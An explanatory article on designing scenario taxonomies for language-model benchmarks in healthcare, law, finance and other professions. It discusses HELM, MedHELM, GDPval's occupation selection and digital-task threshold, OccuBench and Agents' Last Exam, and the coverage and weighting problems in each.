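# Building scenario taxonomies for language-model benchmarks in healthcare, law, finance and other professions

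## What a scenario taxonomy is and why a benchmark needs one

A scenario taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of professional work that a test of language models is meant to cover. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. People use them to draft contracts, read company accounts and write up patients' notes. Researchers and buyers compare models by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule. Each item is a question or assignment for the model. The benchmark's builders have to decide which professions, and which situations within each profession, the items will come from. They record that decision in a scenario taxonomy before they write any items.

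A hospital might want a model to write referral letters, which doctors use to hand patients on to specialists. A supplier recommends a model that has passed a medical licensing exam. The exam consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, but a referral letter has no answer key. Its writer has to go through the patient's record, pick out what the specialist needs and state the question the specialist should answer. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) attributes the popularity of licensing exams as benchmarks to a habit of treating models like people, and argues that clinical practice bears little resemblance to the exams.

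Assessors judge clinical letters on qualities that a multiple-choice exam can hardly measure. In a pilot randomised trial, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, they rated referrals and discharge summaries for simulated cases on medical accuracy, language, conciseness, invented content, validity for clinical use and possible harm. Documents written by the model alone scored lowest on most of these, but about the same as clinicians' unaided documents on possible harm. Clinicians working with the model did best, averaging 8.0 out of 10 for referrals. In *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of work on outpatient clinic letters, Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on accuracy, safety and effectiveness as fragmented, so it is still unclear what a hospital should expect.

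### The basic terms, in one small example

Suppose the hospital builds its own benchmark of 200 items, all in the healthcare sector. A sector is a broad area of professional work. Within the sector, the hospital lists five scenarios. A scenario is a kind of situation, defined by who asks for what, with which material and for what purpose. In one item, for example, a ward doctor asks for a referral letter to a neurologist, based on the patient's notes, so that the neurologist can decide how soon to see the patient. That item belongs to the scenario "referral letter". The cells of a taxonomy are its lowest-level categories, to which the builders assign items. Here each scenario is one cell. The figures below are invented.

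| Cell | Items | Share of items | Share of requests from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual medical question | 160 | 80% | 10% |
| Discharge summary | 20 | 10% | 30% |
| Reply to a patient's message | 15 | 7.5% | 25% |
| Referral letter | 5 | 2.5% | 25% |
| Letter to an insurer | 0 | 0% | 10% |

Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one item. Four of the five cells do, so coverage is 80%, and it would still be 80% if the hospital deleted four of its five referral letters. Representativeness is how closely the mix of items matches the mix of work the benchmark is meant to represent. The hospital's benchmark is a poor match, because factual questions make up four fifths of its items but a tenth of staff requests.

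This mismatch affects the results. A cell's weight is how much its score counts toward the overall score, and in a plain average over items, it equals the cell's share of the items. One model might score 90% on factual questions and 40% on everything else, while another scores 80% throughout. Both would get 80% overall. If the hospital keeps the same items but weights the four tested cells by their share of requests, the first model's score falls to about 46% and the second's stays at 80%.

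Counting items also takes care, because published studies use these words differently. In *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters*, Rattananan (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 letters for five "scenarios": headache, memory problems, stroke, tremor and a compressed nerve root. Each was a single standardised case, for which the model wrote ten letters from the same prompt. In the terms above, these are five items with ten attempts each, all in one cell. The repeats help measure how much the letters vary between attempts, but they don't widen the range of patients.

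### HELM and the list stated in advance

Until the early 2020s, benchmark builders usually gathered existing datasets, each with its own format and score, and published them together. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University instead began by listing the uses they wanted to test. They then chose a subset that was feasible to test and published both the list and the subset.

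The Stanford group built HELM partly because nobody could compare models on the same tests. The papers behind the main models of the time used 405 datasets in all, but Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had none in common. On average, a model had results for 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios. The group raised this to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions.

In HELM, a scenario consists of a task, a domain and a language. The task is what the model should do, such as answer a question or summarise a document. Liang and colleagues describe the domain by the text's genre or subject, who wrote it or whom it concerns, and when it dates from. Stanford publishes these fields for the datasets in HELM, including MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks added after the first version. The last column of the table lists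 the same fields for the hospital's letters.

| Field | LegalBench | MedQA | The hospital's referral letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Multiple-choice question answering | Multiple-choice question answering | Drafting a letter |
| What | Public legal and administrative documents, with manually constructed questions | US medical licensing exams | Patients' notes |
| Who | Lawyers | Problem setters | Doctors and nurses |
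| When | Before 2023 | Before 2020 | Current |
| Language | English | English | English |

MedQA and the referral letters share only a language. A buyer who saw the two columns side by side would need further argument before taking a score on one as evidence about the other.

The fields were meant for datasets, though, and they leave out part of what matters in professional work. "Who" refers to the people behind the text, so the LegalBench entry does not record who would be asking the model for help. A solicitor checking a lease for a landlord and a tenant trying to understand the same lease could produce identical entries, even though they need different answers and a mistake would harm them differently. The definition of a scenario given earlier therefore includes the person who asks and the purpose.

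HELM also had to shorten its list. Ideally it would have tested every combination of task and domain, but there were far too many, so it aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages separately. HELM acknowledges that this can leave some combinations untested. The first version included summarisation, but only of news articles, and some legal text, but only in a reasoning exercise. It did not test the summarising of legal documents, which is a common task for junior lawyers.

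### What a stated list makes visible

The main benefit of the list is that anyone can compare the benchmark against it and see which scenarios are missing. A bundle of datasets doesn't allow this comparison, because its makers never stated the full set of scenarios.

Comparing the taxonomy with the scenarios in the benchmark showed that professional work was poorly covered. Liang and colleagues illustrate the taxonomy's structure with the example of answering questions about recent clinical notes written by doctors in English, but their benchmark had no clinical text. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, they also list financial text, education and customer service as missing, and they doubt that their one source of legal text was realistic enough. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) adds copywriting, which companies were already selling as a service.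 Recording these gaps allowed others to work on filling them, as Stanford researchers later did for medicine with MedHELM.

A list can only expose gaps in coverage of the uses its writers thought to include. Liang and colleagues took their tasks from the subject tracks of a 2022 research conference on language processing. They kept the user-facing ones, which were question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, and added a mixed category of text classification. These headings suit researchers, but a hospital manager would recognise few of them as anybody's job. Liang and colleagues acknowledged the problem, writing that some uses only become conceivable once the technology exists. A benchmark of professional work therefore needs to state its list first, as HELM does, but take the list from a better source.

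### Content validity, and how licensing exams get their questions

In educational testing, content validity is the degree to which a test's items sample the whole of what the test is said to measure. A driving test that consisted entirely of parking would have poor content validity even if it measured parking perfectly.

Construct validity, a related term, is about whether a score reflects the underlying ability at all. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from Stanford AIMS Lab, requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A taxonomy bears directly on content validity but helps much less with construct validity. The hospital could fill the referral cell with 50 multiple-choice questions about good referral letters, but the scores would reflect knowledge about letters more than skill in writing them.

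Organisations that license professionals have to defend their exams to candidates who fail, so they have developed a procedure for writing them. They begin with a job analysis, in which they survey practitioners about which activities their work involves, how often they perform each one and how much it matters. They use the answers to draw up a test blueprint, a table that sets the number or percentage of questions on each topic. They commission questions only once they have this table to fill.

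The NCLEX, the exam that nurses in the United States must pass to get a licence, has a blueprint called the "test plan", which lists activities as short statements of what a newly licensed nurse does. NCSBN (2025), the council of nursing regulators that owns the exam, describes how the plan is revised. An examination committee recommends a draft with the categories, the percentage for each category and the approved activity statements. The nursing regulators give feedback, and the draft then goes to the council's board of directors and its assembly of delegates. For 2026 the committee proposed keeping the percentages for the main categories, renaming "Safety and Infection Control" to "Safety and Infection Prevention and Control", and adding new activity statements. Because the plan records activities and percentages separately, the activities can change while the percentages stay the same.

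The activity statements correspond to scenarios in a benchmark, the categories to the upper levels of the taxonomy, and the percentages to weights. Benchmark builders usually lack the survey and the round of comments from people who are responsible for the profession.

Even so, a licensing exam is not necessarily a good benchmark for models, because its blueprint is designed for the people who sit it. Candidates for a medical or nursing licence have spent years in training, and other people have watched them examine patients and write notes, so the exam can concentrate on what is left to check. A model has no such record, so an exam with excellent content validity for its own purpose can still give the hospital little evidence of how well a model handles referral letters.

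### SOC and O*NET

Few benchmark projects can afford to survey a profession, let alone twenty. The US government publishes two resources that do part of the work.

One is the *Standard Occupational Classification*, or SOC, which federal agencies use to sort workers into occupations when they collect statistics. Its 867 detailed occupations combine into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups. The SOC groups occupations by similar duties and, in some cases, by similar skills, education or training, not by the employer's line of business. It puts a hospital's billing clerks with other office staff rather than with nurses, so a benchmark builder who wants "healthcare" as a sector has to decide whether to include billing.

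The other is O*NET, a free database sponsored by the Department of Labor. It describes what people in each occupation do and lists the knowledge, skills and tools involved. Its most useful part for a taxonomy is a hierarchy of work activities. More than 19,000 task statements, roughly 20 for each occupation with data, link to over 2,000 detailed activities, which are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones. A builder can use whichever level suits the size of the benchmark.

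O*NET extends the SOC's lowest level with more specific occupations. For example, registered nurses are one detailed occupation in the SOC, but O*NET also lists acute care nurses and critical care nurses separately. O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, including all 867 detailed SOC occupations, and provides full data for 923 of those titles.

Many O*NET tasks also have ratings of importance, relevance and frequency, similar to what a job analysis collects. *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* reports that one update brought new task ratings for 78 occupations, and that release 29.3 changed 350 occupations, with emerging tasks related to drones in 55 of them. Ratings for different occupations can therefore date from different years, so a benchmark builder should check the dates before using the ratings as weights.

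A task statement describes what a worker does, but a scenario also specifies who would give the task to a model, with which documents and for what purpose. Many tasks involve lifting, driving or examining a patient, which a text model cannot do. The two resources are most useful as a checklist to avoid missing whole areas of work. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional assignments, uses them to choose its occupations.

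### The order of work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to write guidance on benchmark evaluations, and invited comments on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026. Princeton researchers who commented on the draft describe three stages in it: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. A taxonomy belongs almost entirely to the first stage, where mistakes are easiest to fix.

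The builder of a scenario taxonomy first chooses the sectors and the occupations within them, then divides each sector into scenarios, which works differently in healthcare than in law or finance. The next step is to decide how to distribute a fixed number of items, which can cover many cells thinly or a few cells well. Once the items are assigned, the builder can look for empty cells, overlapping cells and unintended weights. The builder then checks the taxonomy against the labour market as a whole and against usage logs, which record what people have asked deployed models to do. The builder tends to revise the taxonomy after each check.

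## Choosing which sectors and occupations to cover

The choice of sectors can change which model ranks first. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on simulated jobs in ten industries. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first overall, completing 79.6% of the tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked fourth with 69.9%. But Qwen would have ranked first if the benchmark had covered only healthcare and commerce. It completed 81% of the tasks in each, while GPT-5.2 completed 76% in healthcare and 67% in commerce.

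No benchmark covers all professional work, so builders need a rule for choosing what to include. Some rank sectors by their size in the economy. Others start from an official list of occupations, choose fields by the harm that mistakes could cause, or spread their coverage evenly over many fields. These rules produce quite different lists of sectors and occupations.

### Economic size: how GDPval chose its occupations

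*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on assignments modelled on real work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals write the assignments, and others in the same occupation compare the models' work with a human expert's. To choose the occupations, the team began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. Together, these sectors account for about 76% of GDP. Within each sector, the team looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

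In a revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues say they could not afford to collect tasks from every industry, or from every occupation within an industry, so they started with the largest. The table shows the total wages of the occupations they chose in each sector.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Total wages of chosen occupations | Largest occupation | Smallest occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
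| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | $62bn | Property managers ($24.5bn) | Concierges ($1.8bn) |
| Government | 11.3% | $118bn | Compliance officers ($33.8bn) | Recreation workers ($11.5bn) |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199bn | Production supervisors ($51.1bn) | Mechanical engineers ($31.6bn) |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | $741bn | Software developers ($239.2bn) | Project management specialists ($108.8bn) |
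| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586bn | Registered nurses ($323.1bn) | Medical secretaries ($37.9bn) |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407bn | Financial managers ($147.7bn) | Financial and investment analysts ($39.7bn) |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583bn | General and operations managers ($477.2bn) | Private detectives ($2.4bn) |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259bn | Non-technical sales representatives ($103.2bn) | Order clerks ($3.9bn) |
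| Information | 5.4% | $36bn | Producers and directors ($16.6bn) | Film and video editors ($2.4bn) |

A sector can be large by GDP but small by wages. Real estate is the largest of GDPval's nine sectors by GDP, but its five occupations earn a twelfth as much in total wages as the five in professional services. One reason is that GDP includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, which involves hardly any paid work. Because GDPval covers five occupations in every sector, it includes concierges, who earn $1.8 billion in total, but would exclude the sixth-ranked occupation in professional services even if it earned as much as $108 billion.

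The equal places keep the benchmark broad. The ten largest of the 44 occupations earn 64% of the group's wages and the ten smallest earn 2%, so a list ranked by wages alone would consist mostly of managers, nurses, software developers and a few other large professions, with little room for journalists or film editors. A builder who wants an overall score to reflect the economy has to correct for the equal places later with weights.

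### How the classification affects the ranking

The ranking also depends on how finely the official statistics divide each profession. GDPval's 44 occupations include no doctors. The SOC lists cardiologists, emergency physicians and several kinds of surgeon as separate occupations, so each specialty ranks separately against all registered nurses. Lawyers, by contrast, form a single occupation and rank second in their sector. Patwardhan and colleagues also dropped the catch-all groups, such as "Surgeons, All Other". They don't comment on the absence of doctors, but the splitting probably explains much of it. A builder can avoid this by merging closely related occupations before ranking them.

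Each occupation also had to go into one sector, since the wage figures cover a whole occupation across the country. Patwardhan and colleagues put each one in the sector that employed the most people in that occupation in 2023. This put pharmacists in retail, customer service representatives in finance, and supervisors of office staff in health care. General and operations managers, who run businesses of every kind, are also in retail, where they account for over 80% of the listed wages. GDPval's health care score therefore includes office supervisors and leaves out pharmacists, which matters to anyone who reads it as a measure of clinical work.

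Five occupations from each of nine sectors would make 45, but retail has only four. The paper gives no reason. The most likely explanation is that retail ran out of occupations that counted as digital. Its fourth occupation is private detectives, with only $2.4 billion in wages, so the selection was already far down the ranking. Much of the work in shops, such as stocking shelves, is physical, and office jobs that shops share with other businesses were assigned to the sectors that employ more people in them.

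### The 60% test, worked through

GDPval counts an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, after weighting, are digital. Patwardhan and colleagues took each occupation's task statements from O*NET and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each task as either "primarily manual/physical" or "primarily digital/knowledge work", using only 0 or 1.

They weighted the tasks by three O*NET ratings: importance (up to 5), relevance (up to 100) and frequency (up to 7). They divided each rating by its maximum and averaged the three. For example, a task that scores 4 for importance, 80 for relevance and 5 for frequency has an average of (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.71) / 3, or about 0.77. If the averages for all the occupation's tasks add up to 12, this task's weight is 0.77 / 12, or 6.4%.

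The paper includes the full calculation for counter and rental clerks, who hire out equipment and take in items for cleaning or repair. O*NET lists 16 tasks for them, and GPT-4o labelled 10 as digital.

| Task | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute charges and receive payments | Digital | 6.97% |
| Explain rental fees, policies and procedures | Digital | 6.53% |
| Recommend products and services | Digital | 5.67% |
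| Seven other tasks | Digital | 44.69% |
| Greet customers and discuss what they want to rent | Physical | 6.65% |
| Five other tasks | Physical | 29.50% |

The digital tasks add up to 63.86%, just above the 60% threshold, so the occupation passes. If GPT-4o had labelled any one of the ten digital tasks as physical, the total would have fallen below the threshold. Several of the labels are debatable. For example, GPT-4o labelled advising customers on how to use and care for an item as digital, but greeting them and discussing what they need as physical, although a clerk might do both in one conversation at the counter.

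The weighting matters much less than the labels. With equal weights, the clerks would score 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. One reason the weighting matters less is that O*NET records frequency in seven steps, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". These steps are treated as numbers and divided by 7, so an hourly task counts seven times as much as a yearly one on this rating, though a full-time worker might do it some 2,000 times as often. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the steps are categories rather than equal intervals, but reply that a task rated 7 clearly happens more often than one rated 1 and is usually more central to the job.

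Some occupations had no ratings, including three of the 44 (software developers, project management specialists, and financial and investment analysts). The weights for these came from counting tasks. All three score above 96%, so better weights probably wouldn't change the result.

### Moving the threshold

The 60% threshold is a judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes it as a starting point for the first version, meant to focus on occupations where AI could affect productivity most. Patwardhan and colleagues list the digital share of each of the 44 occupations, so readers can see which ones a stricter threshold would exclude.

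| Minimum digital share | Occupations that also drop out | Left of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 44 |
| 65% | Recreation workers; counter and rental clerks | 42 |
| 75% | Concierges; shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 40 |
| 80% | Supervisors of retail, other sales, production and police staff; private detectives; audio and video technicians | 34 |
| 85% | Registered nurses; compliance officers; non-technical sales representatives | 31 |

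Raising the threshold slightly would remove some occupations but have little effect on most readers' conclusions. At 85%, the benchmark would lose registered nurses, who together earn more than the other four health care occupations combined. In most sectors, the next digital occupation in the wage ranking would replace the one removed, so the list would change more than it would shrink. Lowering the threshold could admit better-paid occupations that now fail it, and these would displace the smallest ones, such as concierges.

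The effect of a lower threshold is harder to check because the paper lists scores only for occupations that passed. A builder who sets a threshold can help readers by also publishing scores for occupations that narrowly missed it. For occupations close to the threshold, it would also be sensible to have two or three people who know the job label the tasks independently, which would take minutes for 16 tasks.

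### Can a model judge what is digital?

GPT-4o classified tasks as either physical work or "digital/knowledge work", and neither category clearly covers talking to people. Under OpenAI's description of the test, a task qualifies as digital if it doesn't require action in the physical world. That explains why child, family and school social workers score 92% and registered nurses 81%. Much of their work is speaking with families or patients, which requires neither physical labour nor a computer.

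Patwardhan and colleagues tested the labels against an established framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which scores occupations on five kinds of work, such as analytical work and routine manual work. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on analytical and interpersonal work and lower on manual work. This is good evidence that GPT-4o separated office jobs from manual jobs overall, but weak evidence that it correctly classified an occupation at 58% or 64%, where one label decides the outcome. The framework takes its data from O*NET, so both methods would share any errors in the database.

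The same paper notes that studies of how people use AI also find most use in information-heavy work. This supports the broad division between physical and other work. It doesn't show that a model can produce everything on the "digital" side, and GDPval's other restrictions suggest that it often can't.

### Work that GDPval leaves out

Many tasks in a qualifying occupation are still out of scope. GDPval excludes physical tasks and tasks that need extensive unwritten know-how, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. OpenAI told contributors not to submit confidential material. When reviewers found some, contributors replaced it with realistic fictional data.

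These exclusions affect some occupations far more than others. A software developer can do much of the job alone at a computer, but a social worker spends much of the day talking with families and handling confidential case files. The remaining social work tasks, such as writing up a plan from invented notes, make up a smaller part of the job, so a model's strong score on them is evidence about how well it does the paperwork. Two occupations can both pass the 60% test and still differ widely in how much of the work the benchmark represents.

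GDPval also gives the model a precise request and all the files it needs, and the model has one attempt to produce a finished product. At work, people often have to find out what the job is first. In OpenAI's example, a lawyer might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. To estimate how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

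GDPval presents all of these as limits of a first version. It calls the current set an "initial cut" of knowledge work and describes plans to add occupations, industries and more interactive tasks. This is a reasonable reply for the benchmark itself. But it is a problem when others quote the overall result as a measure of what AI can do across the economy, because the tasks that GDPval leaves out are also hard to automate.

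### American data and wages as value

GDPval's sector sizes, wages and task lists all come from the United States. The experts who wrote the tasks lived mostly in the US, the UK and Canada, and everyone worked in English. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this but don't discuss how the choice would differ elsewhere. In a country where farming makes up more than 5% of GDP, the same rule would include farming. The occupations may differ even where the sectors match, because countries divide work differently between, say, nurses and doctors.

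The 5% rule also leaves gaps in coverage of the US. Education, construction, transport and agriculture are not among the nine sectors, so GDPval does not cover teachers, site managers or freight dispatchers.

Total wages measure how much employers spend on an occupation, which is relevant to a company deciding where a model could save the most money. They are a poor guide to how much the work matters to other people, because either a large number of workers or high pay can raise an occupation's rank, and unpaid work is not counted. GDPval also estimates the value of each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. Half the tasks are worth less than about $147, and the most valuable is worth $32,029. By this measure, an hour-long nursing task has the same value whether a mistake in it would be harmless or fatal.

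Patwardhan and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that their estimates of the time and money models could save leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be very high in some fields. They also had experts rate the severity of GPT-5's failures, defined as cases where graders preferred the human's work. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. Since wages don't reflect such risks, designers of a safety-focused benchmark need another way to choose sectors.

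### Starting from a list of occupations

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) chose not to rank sectors by economic size when they built *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley. It tests AI agents, models that can operate a computer over many steps, on tasks taken from projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks.

The taxonomy starts from the SOC and O*NET. It groups occupations whose work follows similar steps in similar software and leaves out sectors whose main work isn't meaningfully digital, which results in 55 subdomains in 13 domains. This grouping suits a test of computer use, because two engineers in different industries may use the same design program in similar ways, and a benchmark of computer skills gains little by treating them as separate. GDPval would put their occupations in different sectors if most people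 in each occupation worked in a different industry.

One advantage of starting from the full list instead of using a 5% cut-off is that small fields can be included. The builder can also use the list to check what other benchmarks cover. Sun and colleagues used a language model to map 16 major earlier benchmarks onto their 55 subdomains, and found that 13 subdomains appeared in none of them. That number depends on how they drew their categories, and would have been different if they had divided engineering more finely and media less finely.

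But a list of occupations doesn't show which ones to prioritize, because a subdomain with a few thousand workers gets a line just as one with millions does. The SOC also dates from 2018, so builders who rely on it have to add newer kinds of work by hand.

The mix of work in *Agents' Last Exam* also depends on how its tasks were collected. Outside experts submitted 960 of the 1,490 task instances, and the project commissioned the other 530. Every subdomain has at least one instance, counting the 323 still awaiting quality checks, but how many more each has depends partly on which experts chose to contribute.

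Each task must also have a result that can be checked against a reference or a clear rubric. Sun and colleagues would reject designing a role-playing game with monsters, for example, because there is no objective target. They would accept reproducing an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. This requirement makes scoring far more reliable. But game designers are usually paid to come up with something new, so a benchmark can include the occupation but leave out its most typical work. Builders who require automatic checks should look at which occupations lose the most tasks as a result.

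### Stakes: using a legal list

A builder who cares most about harm can start from a law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists in its Annex III eight areas where AI systems can count as high-risk and have to meet stricter requirements:

- biometrics, such as recognising people from their faces
- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply
- education and vocational training
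- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services and benefits, public and private
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The Act lists specific uses under each area. The education uses include grading students and deciding admissions, the employment uses include filtering job applications, and the essential services uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. These entries are closer to scenarios than sector names are, because they describe what the system does and to whom.

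The list would lead to a very different benchmark from GDPval, whose 44 occupations don't include teachers, recruiters, loan officers, judges or border officials. In each of these jobs, a mistake usually harms someone other than the user. An employer may never notice that a model has rejected a good applicant, which is a reason to test for such mistakes in advance.

However, the annex is a poor guide to professional work as a whole. It covers systems that help courts interpret the law, but not those that help a solicitor draft a contract for a private client. AI in medical devices can be high-risk, but mostly under the Act's separate product-safety rules, so the annex includes little of healthcare beyond emergency calls and triage. The Act also exempts some systems within the listed areas, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. The annex is best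 used after choosing sectors by another rule, to check whether any high-risk use within them is missing.

Benchmark designers could also choose by demand, for example by asking workers which tasks they would like to hand over. The answers would favour tedious tasks, such as filling in forms, over tasks people enjoy or feel responsible for. This is useful for a company that wants staff to adopt a tool, but less so for measuring what models could do to employment, because employers may automate work that employees would rather keep. Workers may also leave out tasks they don't believe a model could do, so the answers can become outdated as models improve.

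### An equal spread, and what filtering does to it

OccuBench, from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, aims to cover as many fields as possible. It has 100 scenarios in 65 specialised domains, including fish farming, customs clearance and nuclear safety, with no more than three scenarios per domain. Each scenario corresponds to a real job. It also favours work that no existing benchmark could test.

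They could include such fields because they simulate the workplace with a language model. When the tested model looks up a patient or orders a repair, the simulator generates a plausible response. This removes the need for access to a hospital's or power station's systems and partly avoids the confidentiality problem that limits GDPval. But a field can only be included if the simulator can accurately reproduce how it works, and even strong models can fail at this. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the simulator, it added two empty rooms to an emergency department, and the tested model failed for using one of them. Average scores for eight models were 67.9% with the usual simulator and 29.3% with GPT-5.2.

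The limit of three per domain also leaves industries unequally represented, because some contain more domains than others. Business has 19 scenarios, technology 16 and science four. Healthcare, agriculture and public service have seven each. To weight industries equally, a reader would have to average the ten industry scores instead of using the overall score.

The spread changed again when Hu and colleagues filtered the tasks by difficulty. They had planned 16 sub-topics for each scenario, or 1,600 in all, but ended up with 382 task instances. They removed tasks that a model always completed unaided, tasks with a success rate of zero, which they considered unsolvable, and tasks with faulty tools. For each remaining task, they kept the version with the lowest unaided success rate. All 100 scenarios still had at least one instance, but some had more than others.

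The paper doesn't list the number of instances in each industry, but the scores allow an estimate. Every model's score in public service is a multiple of 4%, which is what 25 instances would produce. By the same reasoning, healthcare has about 21 instances and agriculture about 31. The three industries started with seven scenarios each, but agriculture now counts for roughly 1.5 times as much as healthcare in the overall score. This extra weight was unintended and probably arose because agriculture had more tasks of a suitable difficulty.

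Filtering by difficulty makes sense when the aim is to compare models, since a task that every model passes doesn't help distinguish them. But it removes routine work that models already do well, which may be much of what a workplace needs. It also makes industries harder to compare. Hu and colleagues report average scores ranging from 56.2% in transport, the hardest industry, to 70.1% in business, the easiest, and attribute the difference to the complexity of the work. Part of the difference could arise because the filter removed more easy tasks in some industries than in others. Separating the two explanations would require the success rates from before the filtering.

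### Choosing a rule for a particular benchmark

The choice of sectors and occupations depends on what the builder wants to claim from the scores. For claims about economic impact, ranking occupations by wages is a defensible start, as long as the builder merges professions that the statistics split and reports how much of each job the tasks leave out. For claims about safety, the builder should start from the possible harms and include rare situations that a wage ranking would miss. Spreading coverage evenly helps find unexpected weaknesses, but the average score has no obvious meaning for any particular employer.

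A builder can also combine rules in stages. A national health service might start with every occupation it employs, merge the medical specialties, and keep the largest groups. It could then add smaller groups whose mistakes are especially dangerous, such as staff who prepare chemotherapy. It should record the reason and the supporting figure for each addition or removal, including the removal of occupations that fell just below the threshold. Readers who disagree with the threshold can then work out what a different one would have changed.

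## Dividing healthcare into scenarios

A benchmark builder who has chosen healthcare still has to decide what counts as a separate scenario within it. Writing a discharge summary is clearly different from replying to a worried patient, but it is less clear whether discharge summaries in cardiology and psychiatry should be separate scenarios. Some published taxonomies divide healthcare by the type of work, and others by what a conversation demands of the model, by medical specialty or by the job of the person asking.

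MedHELM, which extends HELM to medicine, has one of the most detailed healthcare taxonomies. It also includes results from a survey of clinicians about its list, so readers can judge how well the list was checked.

### The gap in earlier evaluations

MedHELM was a response to a gap that some of its researchers had documented in 2024. Bedi, Liu and colleagues classified 519 studies of language models in healthcare, dating from January 2022 to February 2024, for *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, which the medical journal JAMA later published. Only 5% used real patient data. The table shows how often the studies tested some of the tasks.

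| Task | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, such as exam questions | 44.5% |
| Making diagnoses | 19.5% |
| Educating patients | 17.7% |
| Taking clinical notes | 0.8% |
| Generating referrals | 0.6% |
| Writing prescriptions | 0.2% |
| Assigning billing codes | 0.2% |

Knowledge and diagnosis together account for 64% of the studies. Three studies cover referrals, and the last two rows represent one study each.

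Exams were an obvious choice in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, because they come with answer keys, while patients' records are confidential. But *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 studies of healthcare models that look up documents before answering, suggests that the narrow focus has lasted. Of these studies, 56.7% tested clinical question answering, 44.6% tested decision support, and only a small cluster covered administration.

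### How MedHELM's builders made their list

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) first described MedHELM in a preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, in January 2026.

The MedHELM team started from the review, which had sorted its studies into 19 types of healthcare task. The review's authors had compiled these types from public lists of healthcare tasks and competencies, with advice from doctors. The MedHELM team worked with one clinician, a co-author of the review, to reorganise the material into 98 tasks, 21 subcategories and five categories. They wanted every task to be something care providers routinely do, and tried to keep the categories from overlapping.

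The team then gave 29 clinicians from 14 specialties a survey that took about half an hour. The clinicians first assigned each subcategory to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of their answers matched the team's. They then rated how completely the list covered routine medical tasks, from 1 (very few) to 5 (all), and the average was 4.21. The team used their 107 written comments to revise the list to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks.

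Finally, the team attached benchmarks to the subcategories. The preprint had 35 benchmarks and the final version has 37. Of those 37, 19 already existed, five came from datasets that nobody had yet used to test language models, and 13 were new. The team found no existing datasets for much administrative work, so it built several of the new benchmarks with Stanford's health system. Twelve of the 13 use electronic health records, which addresses the review's complaint about real patient data.

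| Category | Subcategories | Tasks | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 4 | 30 | 12 |
| Clinical note generation | 4 | 19 | 6 |
| Patient communication and education | 5 | 28 | 8 |
| Medical research assistance | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| Administration and workflow | 4 | 19 | 5 |

Each category has a definition, a rule for what belongs in it and a note of who does the work. For administration, the note lists administrators, office staff and billing specialists. HELM's own fields had no place for this information. When a task could fit in two categories, the team classified it by purpose. For example, summarising a patient's asthma care counts as decision support if a doctor needs the summary to choose a treatment, but as note generation if the summary is for the medical record.

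### From a category to a single item

"Administration and workflow" contains the subcategory "Organizing workflow processes", which has four tasks: scheduling appointments, processing referrals, routing documents and handling requests for health information. The subcategory's only benchmark, ClinicReferral, has 326 items. In the published sample item, the model receives a palliative care consultation note about an 82-year-old woman with advanced pancreatic cancer. It must answer only "A" if she meets the criteria for referral to a particular clinic, or "B" if she does not. The answer is correct if it matches the reference letter.

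The category is broad enough to interest any hospital manager, but the item tests only one decision about one clinic. The subcategory's other three tasks have no items.

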